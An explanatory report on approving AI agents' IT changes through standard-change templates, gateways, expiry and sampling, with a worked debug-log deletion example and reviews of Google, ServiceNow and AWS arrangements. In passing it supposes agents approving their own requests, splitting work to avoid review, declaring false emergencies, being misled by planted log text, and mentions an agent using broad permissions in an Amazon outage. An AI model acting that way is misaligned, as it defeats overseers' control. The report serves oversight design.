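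Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard*, published in June 2026, gives one example of the assessment. It calls a standard change a "routine change". Staff answer six questions about the procedure, covering the users affected, the consequences of failure, the number of teams involved, testing and reversal, timing, and conflicts with other changes. Each answer scores from one to three, and the highest score sets the overall risk. A high-risk procedure can't become a routine change.

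Deleting the logs would fail this test. A mistake could affect the shop's compliance with the law, which scores three however well the company had tested the command. Moving the logs would score lower, since one team can do it, the move is easy to test, and the originals stay in place until the copy is complete. It would still not count as low-risk, because the agent acts when a disk fills up rather than during a maintenance window, and work outside the window scores at least two. Virginia Tech recommends that both its change board and the manager responsible for the system approve moderate-risk procedures.

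That manager must approve every procedure, whatever its risk. Once a procedure is approved, the people or roles named in it may use it as often as needed. Under the standard, a manager who requests a normal change to her own system should get approval from a peer or supervisor, but there is no matching rule for routine procedures, so she could write a low-risk procedure and approve it herself. A company that uses agents should close this gap, because one person's mistake would be repeated in every run.

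The authorised procedure goes into a catalogue, and each run starts from its catalogue entry. ServiceNow's *Create a standard change request from the catalog* (2026) has separate lists for networks and servers. Stanford lets only one named group use each template and locks the risk assessment for every run, but lets the user edit the change plan. That may suit an experienced engineer who has to adapt a step, but an agent could write a new plan under a risk assessment made for the old one, so the plan should also be locked when an agent uses the template.

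Nobody approves the individual runs, but Virginia Tech still requires a record of each one. The record identifies the procedure, so an auditor can trace the run back to the approval. It must also include the university directory entry of the person who created it. The standard allows automation to run a procedure but does not mention AI agents, so a university that used an agent would have to decide whose name to enter.

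Successful runs need no review afterwards. If a run fails or has an unexpected effect, Virginia Tech requires a review, which should look for the cause and recommend revisions. Virginia Tech also recommends reassessing each procedure from time to time, because the systems around it change. For instance, moving the logs might become unsafe if a new fraud-detection program started reading them from the old location.

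Amending a standard change means approving it again. In ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* (2026), an approved amendment becomes a new version of the template, and later requests follow that version. Withdrawing a template requires a written justification and approval from the change management team. That is too slow if an agent is moving the wrong files, so the engineer on duty should be able to suspend the agent's permission at once and do the paperwork later.

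### Rules and exceptions

Under Wesleyan's policy, approved in November 2025, standard changes need no approval, but any exception to the policy needs written approval from a member of the IT leadership team.

Suppose the company forbids all changes to the shop's servers, including standard ones, in the week before Christmas. If a disk fills up on 20 December, a manager could grant an exception for one move. The agent would need another exception for a move on 21 December. After Christmas, it could go back to running the standard change.

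The table compares the types of change with exceptions. Wesleyan's policy does not set a duration for exceptions or describe what happens after a failure, so much of the last column comes from the definition of an exception.

| | Standard change | Normal change | Emergency change | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is authorised | A type of change, with its procedure | One particular change | One urgent change, no larger than necessary | A departure from a rule |
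| By whom | The system's manager, a change board or both | The system's manager, and a board if the risk is high | A few senior people, or staff whose jobs include this authority | Someone with authority over the rule |
| When | Once, before the first run | Before each change | Before the change if possible, by phone or message | Before the departure |
| For how long | Until someone amends or withdraws it | For that change, within its agreed time | Until the emergency is under control | For one case, or until a stated date |
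| Evidence needed | Past successes, tests and a risk assessment | A risk assessment, tests and a plan for reversal | A serious fault, or one about to happen | A reason why the rule should not apply this time |
| After a failure | Review the procedure, then amend or withdraw it | Reverse the change and review it | Restore service, then review the change and the use of the emergency process | End the exception and review the decision to grant it |

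Each successful run of a standard change adds to the evidence for it, whereas managers may grant the same exception ten times without anyone reviewing the ten cases together. If managers allow the log move every December, the ban is probably too broad, and the company should rewrite it to permit that move. If they keep granting exceptions for some other harmless task, the catalogue may need a standard change for it. But managers may also be granting exceptions too easily, so the company should check what happened after each one before turning the practice into a rule.

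### The "always allow" button

Many agent tools offer lasting permission when the user wants to get on with something else. In the code editor VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, the user can approve an exact command, every command that begins the same way, or all commands, and the approval can last for the session, for the project or permanently. In Snowflake's agent, "always allow" stops the tool from ever prompting for approval on that machine again, with some exceptions listed in Snowflake's *Permission modes*. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, approval of a shell command is permanent for that project, but approval of file edits ends with the session.

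The motive for saving an approval is usually to save time. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a plan for saving users' choices to a file, points out that users otherwise have to approve the same routine commands in every session. The complaint is reasonable, but a button that saves an approval creates neither a standard change nor an exception. Nobody has examined past runs or assessed the risk, as they would for a standard change, or given a reason for departing from a rule in one case, as they would for an exception. The permission may also have no end date.

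Some of these permissions have limits, but mostly on the wording of the command. Suppose the engineer presses "always allow" for the exact command that deletes compressed logs more than 120 days old. In January, that command deletes different files than it did in October. By January, the lawyers may have asked staff to keep some of those files, or another team may have started storing compressed backups in the same directory.

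These permissions may also stay in effect after the person who gave them stops using the machine. Snowflake advises users to clear saved approvals when they hand a machine to someone else. Otherwise, the next engineer's agent would presumably keep permissions that engineer never granted. A standard change, by contrast, has an owner who can answer questions about it even after the people who carry it out have moved on.

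Anthropic says Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains how organisations can require manual approval for particular tools, but calls automatic approval of terminal commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The automatic approval system can fail to detect part of a complicated command.

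AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives cloud customers stricter advice. It accepts lasting approvals, which it calls persistent trust grants, for genuinely routine operations. Each grant should cover a specific command, form of parameters or resource. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or require someone to reconfirm the grant at set intervals. Customers should be able to audit and revoke every grant, and should never issue one that covers all future operations of a type regardless of their parameters. AWS also advises against letting a language model set the risk level if the model reads the untrusted content associated with the request.

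Under this guidance, the engineer could let the agent move old logs from one named directory to one named archive, and confirm the grant every three months. AWS lists data deletion among the operations that need stricter approval, so a lasting grant to delete logs would be hard to justify. The guidance nearly describes a standard change, but it doesn't require a record of successful runs or an owner for the grant, and a company should add both.

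Revoking a grant is easy on one machine. VS Code, Snowflake's agent and GitHub's Copilot for the command line each have a command that clears all saved approvals. But if 30 engineers have saved the same approval, the company may have to find out which machines have it and clear all 30. If the permission comes from a shared catalogue, withdrawing it once can stop new runs for everyone.

### How much reviewing it saves

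Suppose a hypothetical company's agents make 200 requests a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 6.7 hours, most of a working day. If 170 of the requests match pre-approved standard changes, reviewing the other 30 takes one hour. The reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the 30 and still finish in two and a half hours.

Authorising the standard changes also takes time. If the 170 requests fall into ten types and each type takes four hours to assess, the company first spends 40 hours on assessment. It then saves 5.7 hours a day and recovers that time in a little over seven working days. Authorising a change that happens only once a month would save two minutes a month, so the company would need ten years to recover the four hours. This is a practical reason to require that standard changes be common, although a rare one may still be worth authorising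 in advance if it cannot wait for an approver.

The proportion of requests that match a standard change matters most, and it will vary between companies. Atlassian expects it to grow as an organisation learns from past incidents. AWS suggests that good automated testing may let companies treat some deployments as standard that they would once have assessed individually. Karu (2023), who worked on the revision of ITIL's practices, writes that teams can automate or simplify many formal steps when a change has little effect on others. Atlassian and AWS sell tools for this kind of work, so they have an interest in wider use of standard changes. None of the three gives figures for how often such changes fail.

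The main drawback of a standard change is that a mistake repeats. Wrongly approving a single request causes one bad change, but if one of the ten standard changes has a fault, runs 17 times a day and nobody notices for a week, 119 runs go wrong. The company should therefore use some of the hours it saves to check a sample of the runs, including those recorded as successful.

### Emergencies when nobody is available

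An emergency change still needs someone's authority, but organisations make that authority easier to get. UCF IT (2017), at the University of Central Florida, asks at least two members of the change board to meet with the change's owner. The University of North Dakota accepts a phone call, text or email from one of a few named senior people, and staff complete the formal request afterwards. Virginia Tech recommends writing the authority into the job descriptions of the technical staff responsible for each system, so that an administrator working alone at night can act without contacting anyone first.

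An agent doesn't have a job description in this sense, and it can't answer for its judgement the next day. If a disk is about to stop the shop from taking orders, the agent should first call the engineer on duty. If nobody answers, it is right to refuse a deletion, but the shop will go down if the agent can do nothing else.

The company can prepare for this by authorising a small, reversible measure in advance. The agent might move just enough logs to keep the database running until morning, or add a fixed amount of storage. This would be a standard change, even during an emergency, because people had assessed it beforehand. Virginia Tech recommends limiting emergency changes to what the situation requires and leaving the rest to the normal process, so the agent would leave the clean-up script alone until an engineer was awake to review it.

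The agent should not decide for itself that there is an emergency, because it could then get a lighter review by describing its request as urgent. A fixed rule based on measurements would be safer, such as declaring an emergency when less than 2% of the disk is free and the database is reporting failed writes.

Approval after the fact is much weaker than approval beforehand because a refusal can no longer prevent the change, such as an agent's deletion of logs. Virginia Tech's standard accordingly describes the later signature as an acknowledgement of the change, not an approval. In Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management*, the service's owner may approve an emergency change "directly or implicitly", which could mean that silence counts as approval. The UNT System, a group of public universities in Texas, requires one approval from its emergency board, documented within 24 business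 hours of the change. With eight-hour days, that is three working days, during which an agent could make hundreds more changes.

If late approval becomes routine, people have little reason to ask in advance. UCF's definition therefore excludes a normal change that someone submitted too late for the board. Boston University puts urgent requests made at short notice in a separate category, and the change manager or the emergency board approves them. The University of North Dakota reviews every emergency change, partly to check that staff are not misusing the process, and Metro State lists a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning. If the agent has to make an emergency change every third night because the same server's disk is full, the company should find out why it keeps filling up.

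## What must a standard change define before an agent may run it?

Suppose the engineer has now reviewed the shop's logs with the lawyers. The lawyers need the order and payment logs, but not the debug logs, which the web servers write so programmers can trace faults. The company can therefore delete old debug logs without risk of breaking the law, and it decides to write a standard change that lets the agent do this.

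Virginia Tech recommends that the document for a standard change procedure state its purpose, who may use it, how risky it is, how staff tested it, and when someone approved it and any revisions. That is probably enough for an engineer, who would notice if the procedure was about to delete something odd. For an agent, the company also has to write down, in a form a program can check, the limits an engineer would apply without thinking.

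### A template for deleting old debug logs

The company's template might look like this. The names and numbers are made up.

| Item | What the template sets |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Free disk space on a web server after ordinary traffic has filled it with debug logs |
| Who may run it | The disk agent, on the model version that the company tested |
| Servers | web-01 to web-12, listed by name |
| Folder | `/var/log/shop/debug` and nothing outside it |
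| Files | Compressed logs that no program has changed for 120 days |
| Maximum per run | 400 files and 20 GB |
| Conditions beforehand | Disk at least 85% full; no open security incident on the server; debug logs not on the lawyers' list of records to keep |
| Dry run | The script lists the files it would delete, with their sizes, and changes nothing |
| Script | `clean-debug-logs`, version 1.4, identified by its digest |
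| Frequency | One run per server per day, and three runs per hour across all servers |
| Check afterwards | After ten minutes: disk below 80% full, shop taking orders, copies of the deleted files readable |
| Recovery | Copies stay in separate storage for seven days, and a tested script can put them back |
| Stop conditions | Any error, any file that was not in the dry run, a failed check, or an order from the engineer on duty |
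| Owner | L. Brandt, head of the web team |
| Approved by | M. Okafor, 12 October 2026 |
| Expires | 12 January 2027 |

The agent supplies only the server's name. The gateway takes everything else from the template and runs the script itself, so the agent never writes a delete command.

The dry run turns "old debug logs" into a list of actual files. The gateway compares this list with the limits, and the script may then delete only the listed files. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that Google's agents act on to support a dry run, so that people and safety software can predict what an action will do.

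An accident at Kyoto University shows why the template names an exact version of the script. HPE, which supplied the university's supercomputer, had written a backup script that also deleted log files older than 10 days. According to HPE's apology, as translated by The Stack, the company renamed a variable in the delete command to make the script easier to read. It then overwrote the old version while it was still running, and the computer loaded the new text partway through.

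The script deleted research data instead of logs. According to the university's figures, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Kyoto University Lost 77TB of Research Data Due to “Accident” During Backup* (2022), the supercomputer lost roughly 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups over about 43 hours in December 2021, and the backups could not restore the files of four of those groups.

Checking the script's digest at the start would not have prevented this, because the script was overwritten only after it started. The gateway therefore has to run a copy that nobody can overwrite. The age limit didn't help either, because nobody had updated the lost files since 3 December, so they were old enough to delete but in the wrong place. A maximum of 400 files would have stopped the script almost at once.

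Kyoto University later replaced the faulty step with a method that deletes nothing. It also changed its backups to keep files for about a week after they are deleted from the main storage. The template's holding storage does the same job, because the script copies each file there and checks the copy before removing the original.

The deletion can be reversed only during the week's delay. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* would let agents act alone only on low-risk, reversible actions, and would have a person approve anything irreversible. On a strict reading, a person should approve emptying the holding storage, but the company in this example lets it empty automatically.

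The gateway's monitoring program, not the agent, makes the check afterwards. This follows the *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) of the IRS, the American tax authority. The policy calls for validation by someone independent of the implementation where practicable, and it requires a recovery method that staff have validated. The company should therefore occasionally restore some deleted logs to test the recovery script.

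### Three requests

On 14 October the disk of web-04 reaches 88%. The agent investigates the alert, finds a large folder of debug logs and asks to run the standard change. The dry run lists 340 files totalling 14 GB. The gateway checks that the server, folder, file ages and volume are within the limits and that the conditions are met, then runs the script without asking anyone. Ten minutes later the disk is 74% full, the copies are readable and customers are placing orders. The gateway closes the record, which Brandt may later include when she checks a sample of runs.

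The next day the agent makes the same request for web-07. A programmer turned on very detailed logging there in the spring and forgot to turn it off, so the dry run lists 46 GB of files. This is more than twice the maximum, so the gateway does not run the script. It turns the request into a normal change and sends the list of files to Okafor's phone.

Okafor will probably approve the deletion, since its size is the only problem. The limit takes a few minutes of his time, and he may also ask why the folder is so large, which would lead him to the forgotten setting. The agent can't avoid his review by splitting the deletion into three smaller batches, because the template allows only one run per server per day.

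On 20 October the disk on web-02 reaches 90% full. The dry run lists 11 GB of old debug logs, every value is within the limits, and the gateway runs the script. But the disk is filling up because an intruder is copying customer records through the web server, and each request adds lines to the debug log. The intruder first got in five months ago, and the script deletes the logs from that week, which show how it happened.

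Nobody has noticed the intruder, so nobody has opened a security incident. The check after the run passes because the disk is below 80% and the shop is working, so the change is recorded as successful. The security team can recover the logs if it discovers the intrusion within seven days, but the evidence is gone if discovery takes two weeks.

An additional condition that sends the request to a person whenever log growth is more than twice the monthly average might have caught this. If the debug logs on web-02 normally grow by 1 GB a day and the intruder had raised that to 6 GB, the rule would have stopped the deletion. Google's system similarly returns a request to human approval if it detects an anomalous state in production. The rule would also stop the agent during a big sale, when someone would have to confirm that the customers were real, and it would miss an intruder who added only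 0.3 GB a day.

### Who decides whether a request fits?

When Okafor approved the template, he considered the general case of a disk full of unneeded debug logs, not the specific case of web-02 on 20 October. AWS writes that lasting approvals move human judgement "from moment-to-moment to at-grant time". This leaves open who decides, when the change runs, whether the case is the kind the approver had in mind.

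Under Virginia Tech's standard, staff need no further approval if they apply a procedure "for its intended and documented purpose". The purpose stated in the company's template is to clear up after ordinary traffic, so the approval arguably did not cover the third request, even though every number matched.

Letting the agent decide whether a request qualifies as a standard change would be a form of self-approval. The agent might catch a problem that the template's limits would miss. While investigating the alert, for example, it might have noticed thousands of requests for customer records from a single address. But it would be under the same pressure to finish the task as in any self-approval, and planted text could mislead it in the same way. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) treats every log line as untrusted input because of that second risk.

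Text planted to mislead an agent doesn't change how ordinary code applies a limit. Meesala, who built an agent for a simulated set of services and saw it make confident mistakes, describes a short program that checks each configuration change the agent proposes. The number of database connections, for example, must be between 5 and 100. If the agent proposes 500, or a setting that the program doesn't list, the program blocks the change whatever reasons the agent gives. Engineers can also test such a program with harmless requests just inside and just outside each limit.

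The two can work together if only the code can let a request through and the agent can only stop it. The gateway would run the script only if every measured condition held and the agent had reported nothing unusual about the cause. AWS recommends a similar arrangement, in which a language model's opinion of the risk is optional and fixed rules determine the outcome. Meesala also wants an agent to escalate when it has little evidence, and failing to find out why the logs are growing would be a good reason to call the engineer.

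Code still cannot check some relevant facts. It can measure how full the disk is, but it can't determine why. It can look for debug logs on the lawyers' list, but the list will be out of date if a lawyer heard about a new lawsuit this morning and hasn't updated it yet. It can read a file's date, but anyone with write access to the file can change that date.

An intruder who knew the template could also create its conditions by filling the disk on purpose to get the old logs deleted. The agent could fill it by accident, for instance by downloading large files during its investigation. The maximum volume and the holding storage therefore matter as much as the conditions, because they limit the damage when a request fits the template but shouldn't have.

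### How many clean runs are enough?

The University of North Dakota requires that staff have executed a standard change "successfully many times". The chance of *n* independent runs without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, leads to a simple rule for how many are enough. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20.

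Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by Hanley. After 60 clean runs, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 5%. It needs 300 clean runs to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

If the twelve web servers together need cleaning about once a day, 60 runs take two months and 300 take ten. A failure rate just below 5% would mean up to 18 failures a year, and a rate just below 1% up to three or four. To show that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, the company would need 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take more than eight years, so no practical record of successes can rule out a rare disaster.

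The company could reasonably grant standard status after 60 clean, individually approved runs if the worst likely failure is a disk that stays full until someone wakes up. It should require a longer record if a failure could permanently lose data, but it would be better to change the procedure so that the data can be restored.

The rule also depends on what counts as a clean run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It calls for checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The run on web-02 looked clean after ten minutes, but it destroyed evidence. A company that counted it as a success would become more confident in the template.

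The University of Central Florida's *UCF IT Change Management Policy & Procedure* (2016) defines success more strictly. A change must meet its objectives in the judgement of the people who use the system, follow its documented plan, finish within its agreed time and cause no incidents. The company could also wait a month before counting a run as successful, to give the security team and the lawyers time to notice if something is missing.

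The past runs also have to resemble future ones. The twelve web servers probably share the same settings, and 60 runs in a quiet summer are weak evidence of how the change will go in the busy weeks before Christmas.

Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, treated a network change as low-risk because earlier, dissimilar changes had succeeded. In 2022 it was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases and at first rated the work as high-risk. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the sixth phase to low-risk after the earlier ones went well, so staff did not have to test it in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. On 8 July they removed a filter while tidying up the configuration of some routers. The core routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers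 lost service.

Even if all the phases had been identical, five successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 45%. But the phases were different changes, so the first five showed very little about the sixth. The algorithm's rule was bad, and the algorithm presumably applied it consistently.

### Runs by people and by earlier models

The company may have a long record of engineers running the same script by hand. That record is good evidence about the script but weaker evidence about the agent, because the engineers also chose when to run it.

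Suppose 300 disks filled up last year. Engineers ran the script 270 times without a failure, and in the other 30 cases they saw something strange and investigated instead. The 270 clean runs suggest a failure rate below about 1.1%. But if the script would have done harm in six of the 30 strange cases, an agent that ran it every time would fail in 2% of the 300 cases. The record would not show this because it includes only the commands that engineers ran.

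Runs by an earlier model have the same weakness. A new model might request the deletion in situations where the old one would have called an engineer, or it might be more careful. If a company changes models twice a year and needs ten months to collect 300 runs, no model will be in use long enough to complete them.

This is a good reason to leave the agent as little to decide as possible. If code chooses the files, checks the conditions and runs the script, a change of model affects only the decision to make a request, so most of the earlier record still applies. The company can test that decision without touching a server, by giving the new model last year's 300 alerts, including the 30 strange ones, and comparing its requests with what the engineers did. Google similarly tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. It lets an agent act without approval only in specific, well-bounded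 situations, and only after sustained, statistically significant success on cases that human experts have checked.

### What ends the approval?

Okafor approved a particular script, run by a particular agent, under the conditions of October 2026. His approval should end when the script, the agent or those conditions change.

Any edit to the script should end its advance approval immediately. The gateway can enforce this automatically, since the new script's digest differs from the one in the template. Small edits should not be exempt. HPE made the edit that led to the data loss at Kyoto partly to improve readability, and a reviewer might well have approved it without close scrutiny.

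The approval ends when the agent gets a new model, because the agent may then request the change at different times. It also ends when a new tool is installed, because the tool may change what the template's words refer to. If the company installed a logging program that wrote order records into the debug folder, the template would let the agent delete files that the lawyers need. The gateway can check the model's version but may not detect the logging program, so whoever installs software on the web servers needs a list of the templates that apply there.

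After a failed run, the gateway should suspend the template until Brandt has found the cause, because an agent can repeat a mistake on three servers in an hour. The University of Central Florida lets its change board turn a standard change into a normal one if it fails routinely, which may be soon enough when people make the changes. One failure in 300 runs also raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. If Brandt repairs the script, the new version's record starts from zero.

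The template has an expiry date so that someone checks for changes that nobody noticed. Before renewing it in January, Brandt should look at a sample of the runs and ask the lawyers and the security team whether anything has changed on their side. The expiry date achieves very little if she renews the template without these checks.

When a template ends or is suspended, the agent can still ask to delete the logs. Each request then goes to a person, as it did before October.

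### Edits by the agent, and fixes that combine

After a few weeks, the agent may have found that a third of its requests exceed 20 GB and that Okafor approved all of them. It could reasonably draft a new version of the template with a 30 GB limit and attach the records.

An agent should not be able to put its own draft of a template into force. If it could, it would be approving its own future requests, and a single edit would affect every later run. In ServiceNow's *Review a change template* (2026), only someone with the change manager role can approve a proposed template. The company can get the same result by giving the agent permission to submit drafts to the catalogue but not to publish them, and by never giving it the change manager role.

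Whoever reviews a draft should compare it with the first approved version as well as the latest. Five successive increases of 25% would each look modest but together would raise the limit from 20 GB to 61 GB. Okafor might have refused a single request for that increase.

Standard changes can also combine to do something nobody approved. Suppose the catalogue contains another harmless fix, which lets the agent move compressed logs to a different folder on the same server when one part of the disk is full. The order logs fill their part of the disk, and the agent moves the oldest ones into the debug folder, which has room. Moving a file doesn't change its date. A week later the disk reaches 85%, and the agent runs the clean-up. The moved order logs are compressed, more than 120 days old and in the permitted folder, so the script deletes them.

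Both runs followed their templates, and neither template allows the deletion of order logs. Each fix could have run cleanly hundreds of times before, because the problem arises only when one fix follows the other.

A single fix can cause similar trouble if the agent repeats it. Restarting one web server is harmless while the other eleven are working, but restarting all twelve at once takes the shop offline. A limit across all servers, such as the template's three runs per hour, prevents this. Google's control system also checks for other actions in progress before it runs a change, which would stop simultaneous restarts but probably not two fixes a week apart.

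Testing every combination is impractical, since ten templates already make 90 ordered pairs, without counting longer chains. For each new template, a reviewer can instead ask whether any existing one could create the conditions it requires or expand what it can affect. A reviewer who asked this about the clean-up would find the fix that moves files between folders. The company could then require the clean-up script to check file names as well as the folder.

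The gateway can also keep a history for each server and send the request to a person if a different standard change has run there in the past two weeks. This check would have stopped the deletion of the order logs, and it would also make faults easier to trace. Rogers had completed several configuration changes in the same maintenance window as the one that caused its outage, and its staff struggled to decide which to reverse. At first they also lacked the failed routers' error logs, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

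## How have Google, ServiceNow, AWS and Microsoft arranged approval?

Google, ServiceNow, AWS and Microsoft have each described real arrangements that partly resemble the illustrative template for deleting debug logs. Google uses its agents on its own services. The other three sell tools that each customer configures, so their documentation shows what a customer could arrange, which may differ from what most customers do. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves.

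### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for the agents that help run Google's services. Software raises the alert at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the remedy | Carries it out | Directs a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
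| 2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| 3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

In the disk case, a level 1 agent would find the old debug logs and suggest deleting them. A level 2 agent would delete them once Okafor agreed, and a level 3 agent would delete them without asking, though it might notify him. A level 4 agent could also try another fix if the deletion didn't free enough space.

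Google's agent for responding to alerts, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. It investigates several possible causes at once and chooses a mitigation, an action that limits the harm from an incident. For critical operations it works at level 2, so an engineer has to accept the mitigation first. For minor incidents it works at level 3 and acts alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain which rule applies when a minor incident calls for a critical operation, as might happen, but the safer reading is that an engineer decides.

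If AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, or if the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident and a record of its investigation to an engineer. If it acts and the alert continues, it investigates again and looks for a new mitigation. Under the stricter debug-log template, a failed check stops further runs. The effects of a second mitigation are harder to predict because the first has already changed the system.

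### Google's gateway

The AI Operator agent can't run commands directly on Google's live systems. It sends each request to a separate gateway, Actus, which offers a list of permitted mitigations, such as adding capacity or moving traffic away from a group of servers. The agent chooses one, and Actus fills in the details and produces an exact plan.

Actus then does a dry run, confirms that the plan relates to an open incident, and looks for other changes in progress. Some checks depend on current conditions. For example, moving traffic away from one group of servers is usually low-risk, but the remaining servers may be overloaded at the busiest time of day, so Google uses software to check that they have enough spare capacity. It applies this check to requests from both people and agents.

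If the risk looks high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus changes a level 3 request, which would have run without approval, to level 2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Engineers can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw level 3 permission from all agents at once. A company has no comparable control if its engineers have saved "always allow" on separate machines.

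Google also forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials. Each agent receives access only when it needs it and has its own identity, so an auditor can tell whether an agent or an engineer acted, which was not possible in the original disk case.

### Is level 3 a standard change?

Level 3 is much like a standard change. It covers defined actions in limited situations, nobody approves each run, and Google requires a record of success. Google's test is better in one respect than counting clean runs, because it measures the agent's judgement, which a record of runs by engineers cannot do. The test compares the agent's chosen mitigation with the one that human experts judged correct, and the details must match exactly. For example, an agent that proposes going back to an earlier version of a program has to name the right program and version.

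A standard change authorises a specific procedure, so with the debug-log template the agent chooses only the server and the time. At level 3, the agent also chooses the procedure. If AI Operator misdiagnoses a fault and picks a listed mitigation, the gateway's checks may all pass even though the action is wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues include an example in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause of an incident and failed to mitigate it.

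The larger difference is in authorisation. An ITIL standard change has an approver, and an auditor can ask that person why that type of change needs no further review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the evidence an agent needs for level 3, but not who examines it, who signs the decision, or whether the permission expires. Google may well have named people responsible for these matters. If it does, level 3 is effectively a standard change with unusually thorough technical checks. If an agent instead moves up whenever its score passes a threshold, the only human decision is the choice of threshold, and whoever chose it may never have considered the particular fix.

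### ServiceNow's change agents

The three ServiceNow change management agents described here prepare the paperwork for changes but don't carry them out. One drafts templates for standard changes. According to ServiceNow's *Standard change template proposal AI agent*, a user gives the agent the number of a past change, and the agent finds similar ones. The user picks the changes that suit the template. The agent then compares how people filled in the mandatory fields, drafts values for the template, and creates a proposal if the user approves the draft.

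This approval doesn't put the template into force, because a change manager still has to approve the proposal. But change managers can also use the drafting agent, so one could accept the agent's draft and then approve the resulting proposal. ServiceNow mentions no rule against this in its description of the agent. A company that uses the agent should require a second person to approve the proposal.

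The proposal's reviewer should ask for the full list of past changes the agent found, because the user may have left out the ones that failed.

ServiceNow does not list, in its description of the agent, which fields stay locked when someone uses the finished template. The agent fetches the mandatory fields, but mandatory only means that somebody has to fill them in, and a later user may still be able to change them. Stanford locks the risk assessment but leaves the change plan open, which suggests that each organisation chooses which fields to lock. For changes that an agent runs, a company should lock as much as the debug-log template does.

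A second agent helps people find existing templates but cannot request a change itself. In ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection create standard change request* (2025), the user first says whether the change is standard, normal or emergency. For a standard change, the agent suggests templates that match the user's description and provides links, and the user creates the request. For a normal or emergency change, the agent only provides a link to the form.

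The agent can still influence the approval by suggesting the wrong template. If an engineer asks to free space on a server full of order logs, the agent might suggest the template for debug logs. Okafor's advance approval for deleting debug logs would then be applied to the order logs. A template with strict limits on folders and file names would stop the deletion, but a loosely worded one might not.

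ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent* (2026) describes the third agent, which writes the plans for carrying out, testing and reversing a change, along with a justification and a risk analysis. The agent shows the user each draft separately and updates the record only with the user's approval. ServiceNow recommends it to approvers as well as to the people who own the change. That could weaken the review, because the agent works from the details in the change request. If those omit the lawyers' interest in the logs, the risk analysis probably will too.

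By default, agents from other companies can't use the agents in the template drafting and change plan groups, but an administrator can allow it. The disk agent could then ask ServiceNow's agent to draft a template, and the company would have to make sure that a person still answered the ServiceNow agent's requests for approval.

### AWS Change Manager

AWS offered automatic approval for some changes years before companies let language models run their servers. It added the feature in August 2021 to Change Manager, part of AWS Systems Manager, a set of tools for operating servers and other cloud resources. The feature was meant for "known and less risky changes", such as a restart (AWS, *Now enable auto-approval of change requests and expedite changes*, 2021).

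Each request in Change Manager starts from a template. The template lists one or more runbooks, which are stored procedures that a computer can run, and the people who must review requests. It also specifies whether a request may run without review. When a change runs, AWS permits only the operations defined in the request. The customer can limit how many servers a change affects at once and how many failures are allowed before it stops. If the runbook includes a script for reversing the change, Change Manager can also run that script.

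A program can also submit a request, so an agent could use Change Manager as an engineer does. For the debug logs, the company would write a runbook containing the clean-up script and its checks, then allow automatic approval in the template.

AWS uses "standard" differently from ITIL. In Change Manager, changes made from a standard template can run only at times the company's calendar permits, and the template can require up to five levels of approval. Changes made from an emergency template can run outside those times but still need the usual approvals. The counterpart of an ITIL standard change is a template with automatic approval switched on.

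AWS's *Reviewing and approving or rejecting change templates* explains that a named reviewer can approve or reject each template and each new version before anyone uses it. But the customer has to turn this requirement on. If it is off, one person could write a template, allow automatic approval and use it without anyone else approving either the type of change or the individual run.

Two other settings need care if agents submit the requests. A template can let the requester choose any runbook instead of one from a list, and AWS's overview doesn't rule out combining this with automatic approval. With both, an agent could do almost anything its runbooks allow. A template can also let the requester choose the approvers, but an agent should not be able to choose who reviews its request.

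According to AWS's *Creating change templates using Builder*, automatic approval lets users bypass reviewers, but they can still name reviewers for any request. This is useful for an engineer who has doubts about a particular server. An agent would need to be told when to ask for a reviewer, and it might never ask for one.

Administrators can also decide who gets automatic approval. AWS's *Controlling access to auto-approval runbook workflows* describes an access rule that prevents chosen users, groups or roles from skipping review, even if the template allows it. The company could apply the rule to the disk agent's role for its first 60 runs while engineers kept using the same template without review. Removing the rule would then be a clear, recorded decision to trust the agent.

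According to AWS's *Configuring Change Manager options and best practices*, every request made during a change freeze, even one that would normally be approved automatically, needs permission from a separate group of freeze approvers or must wait until the freeze ends. The company could use such a freeze to enforce its ban on changes in the week before Christmas.

After a change, staff can see who requested and approved it, which template it used and how Change Manager carried it out. Like any gateway, Change Manager has no control over an agent that makes changes directly, using an engineer's broad permissions, as Kiro apparently did in Amazon's outage.

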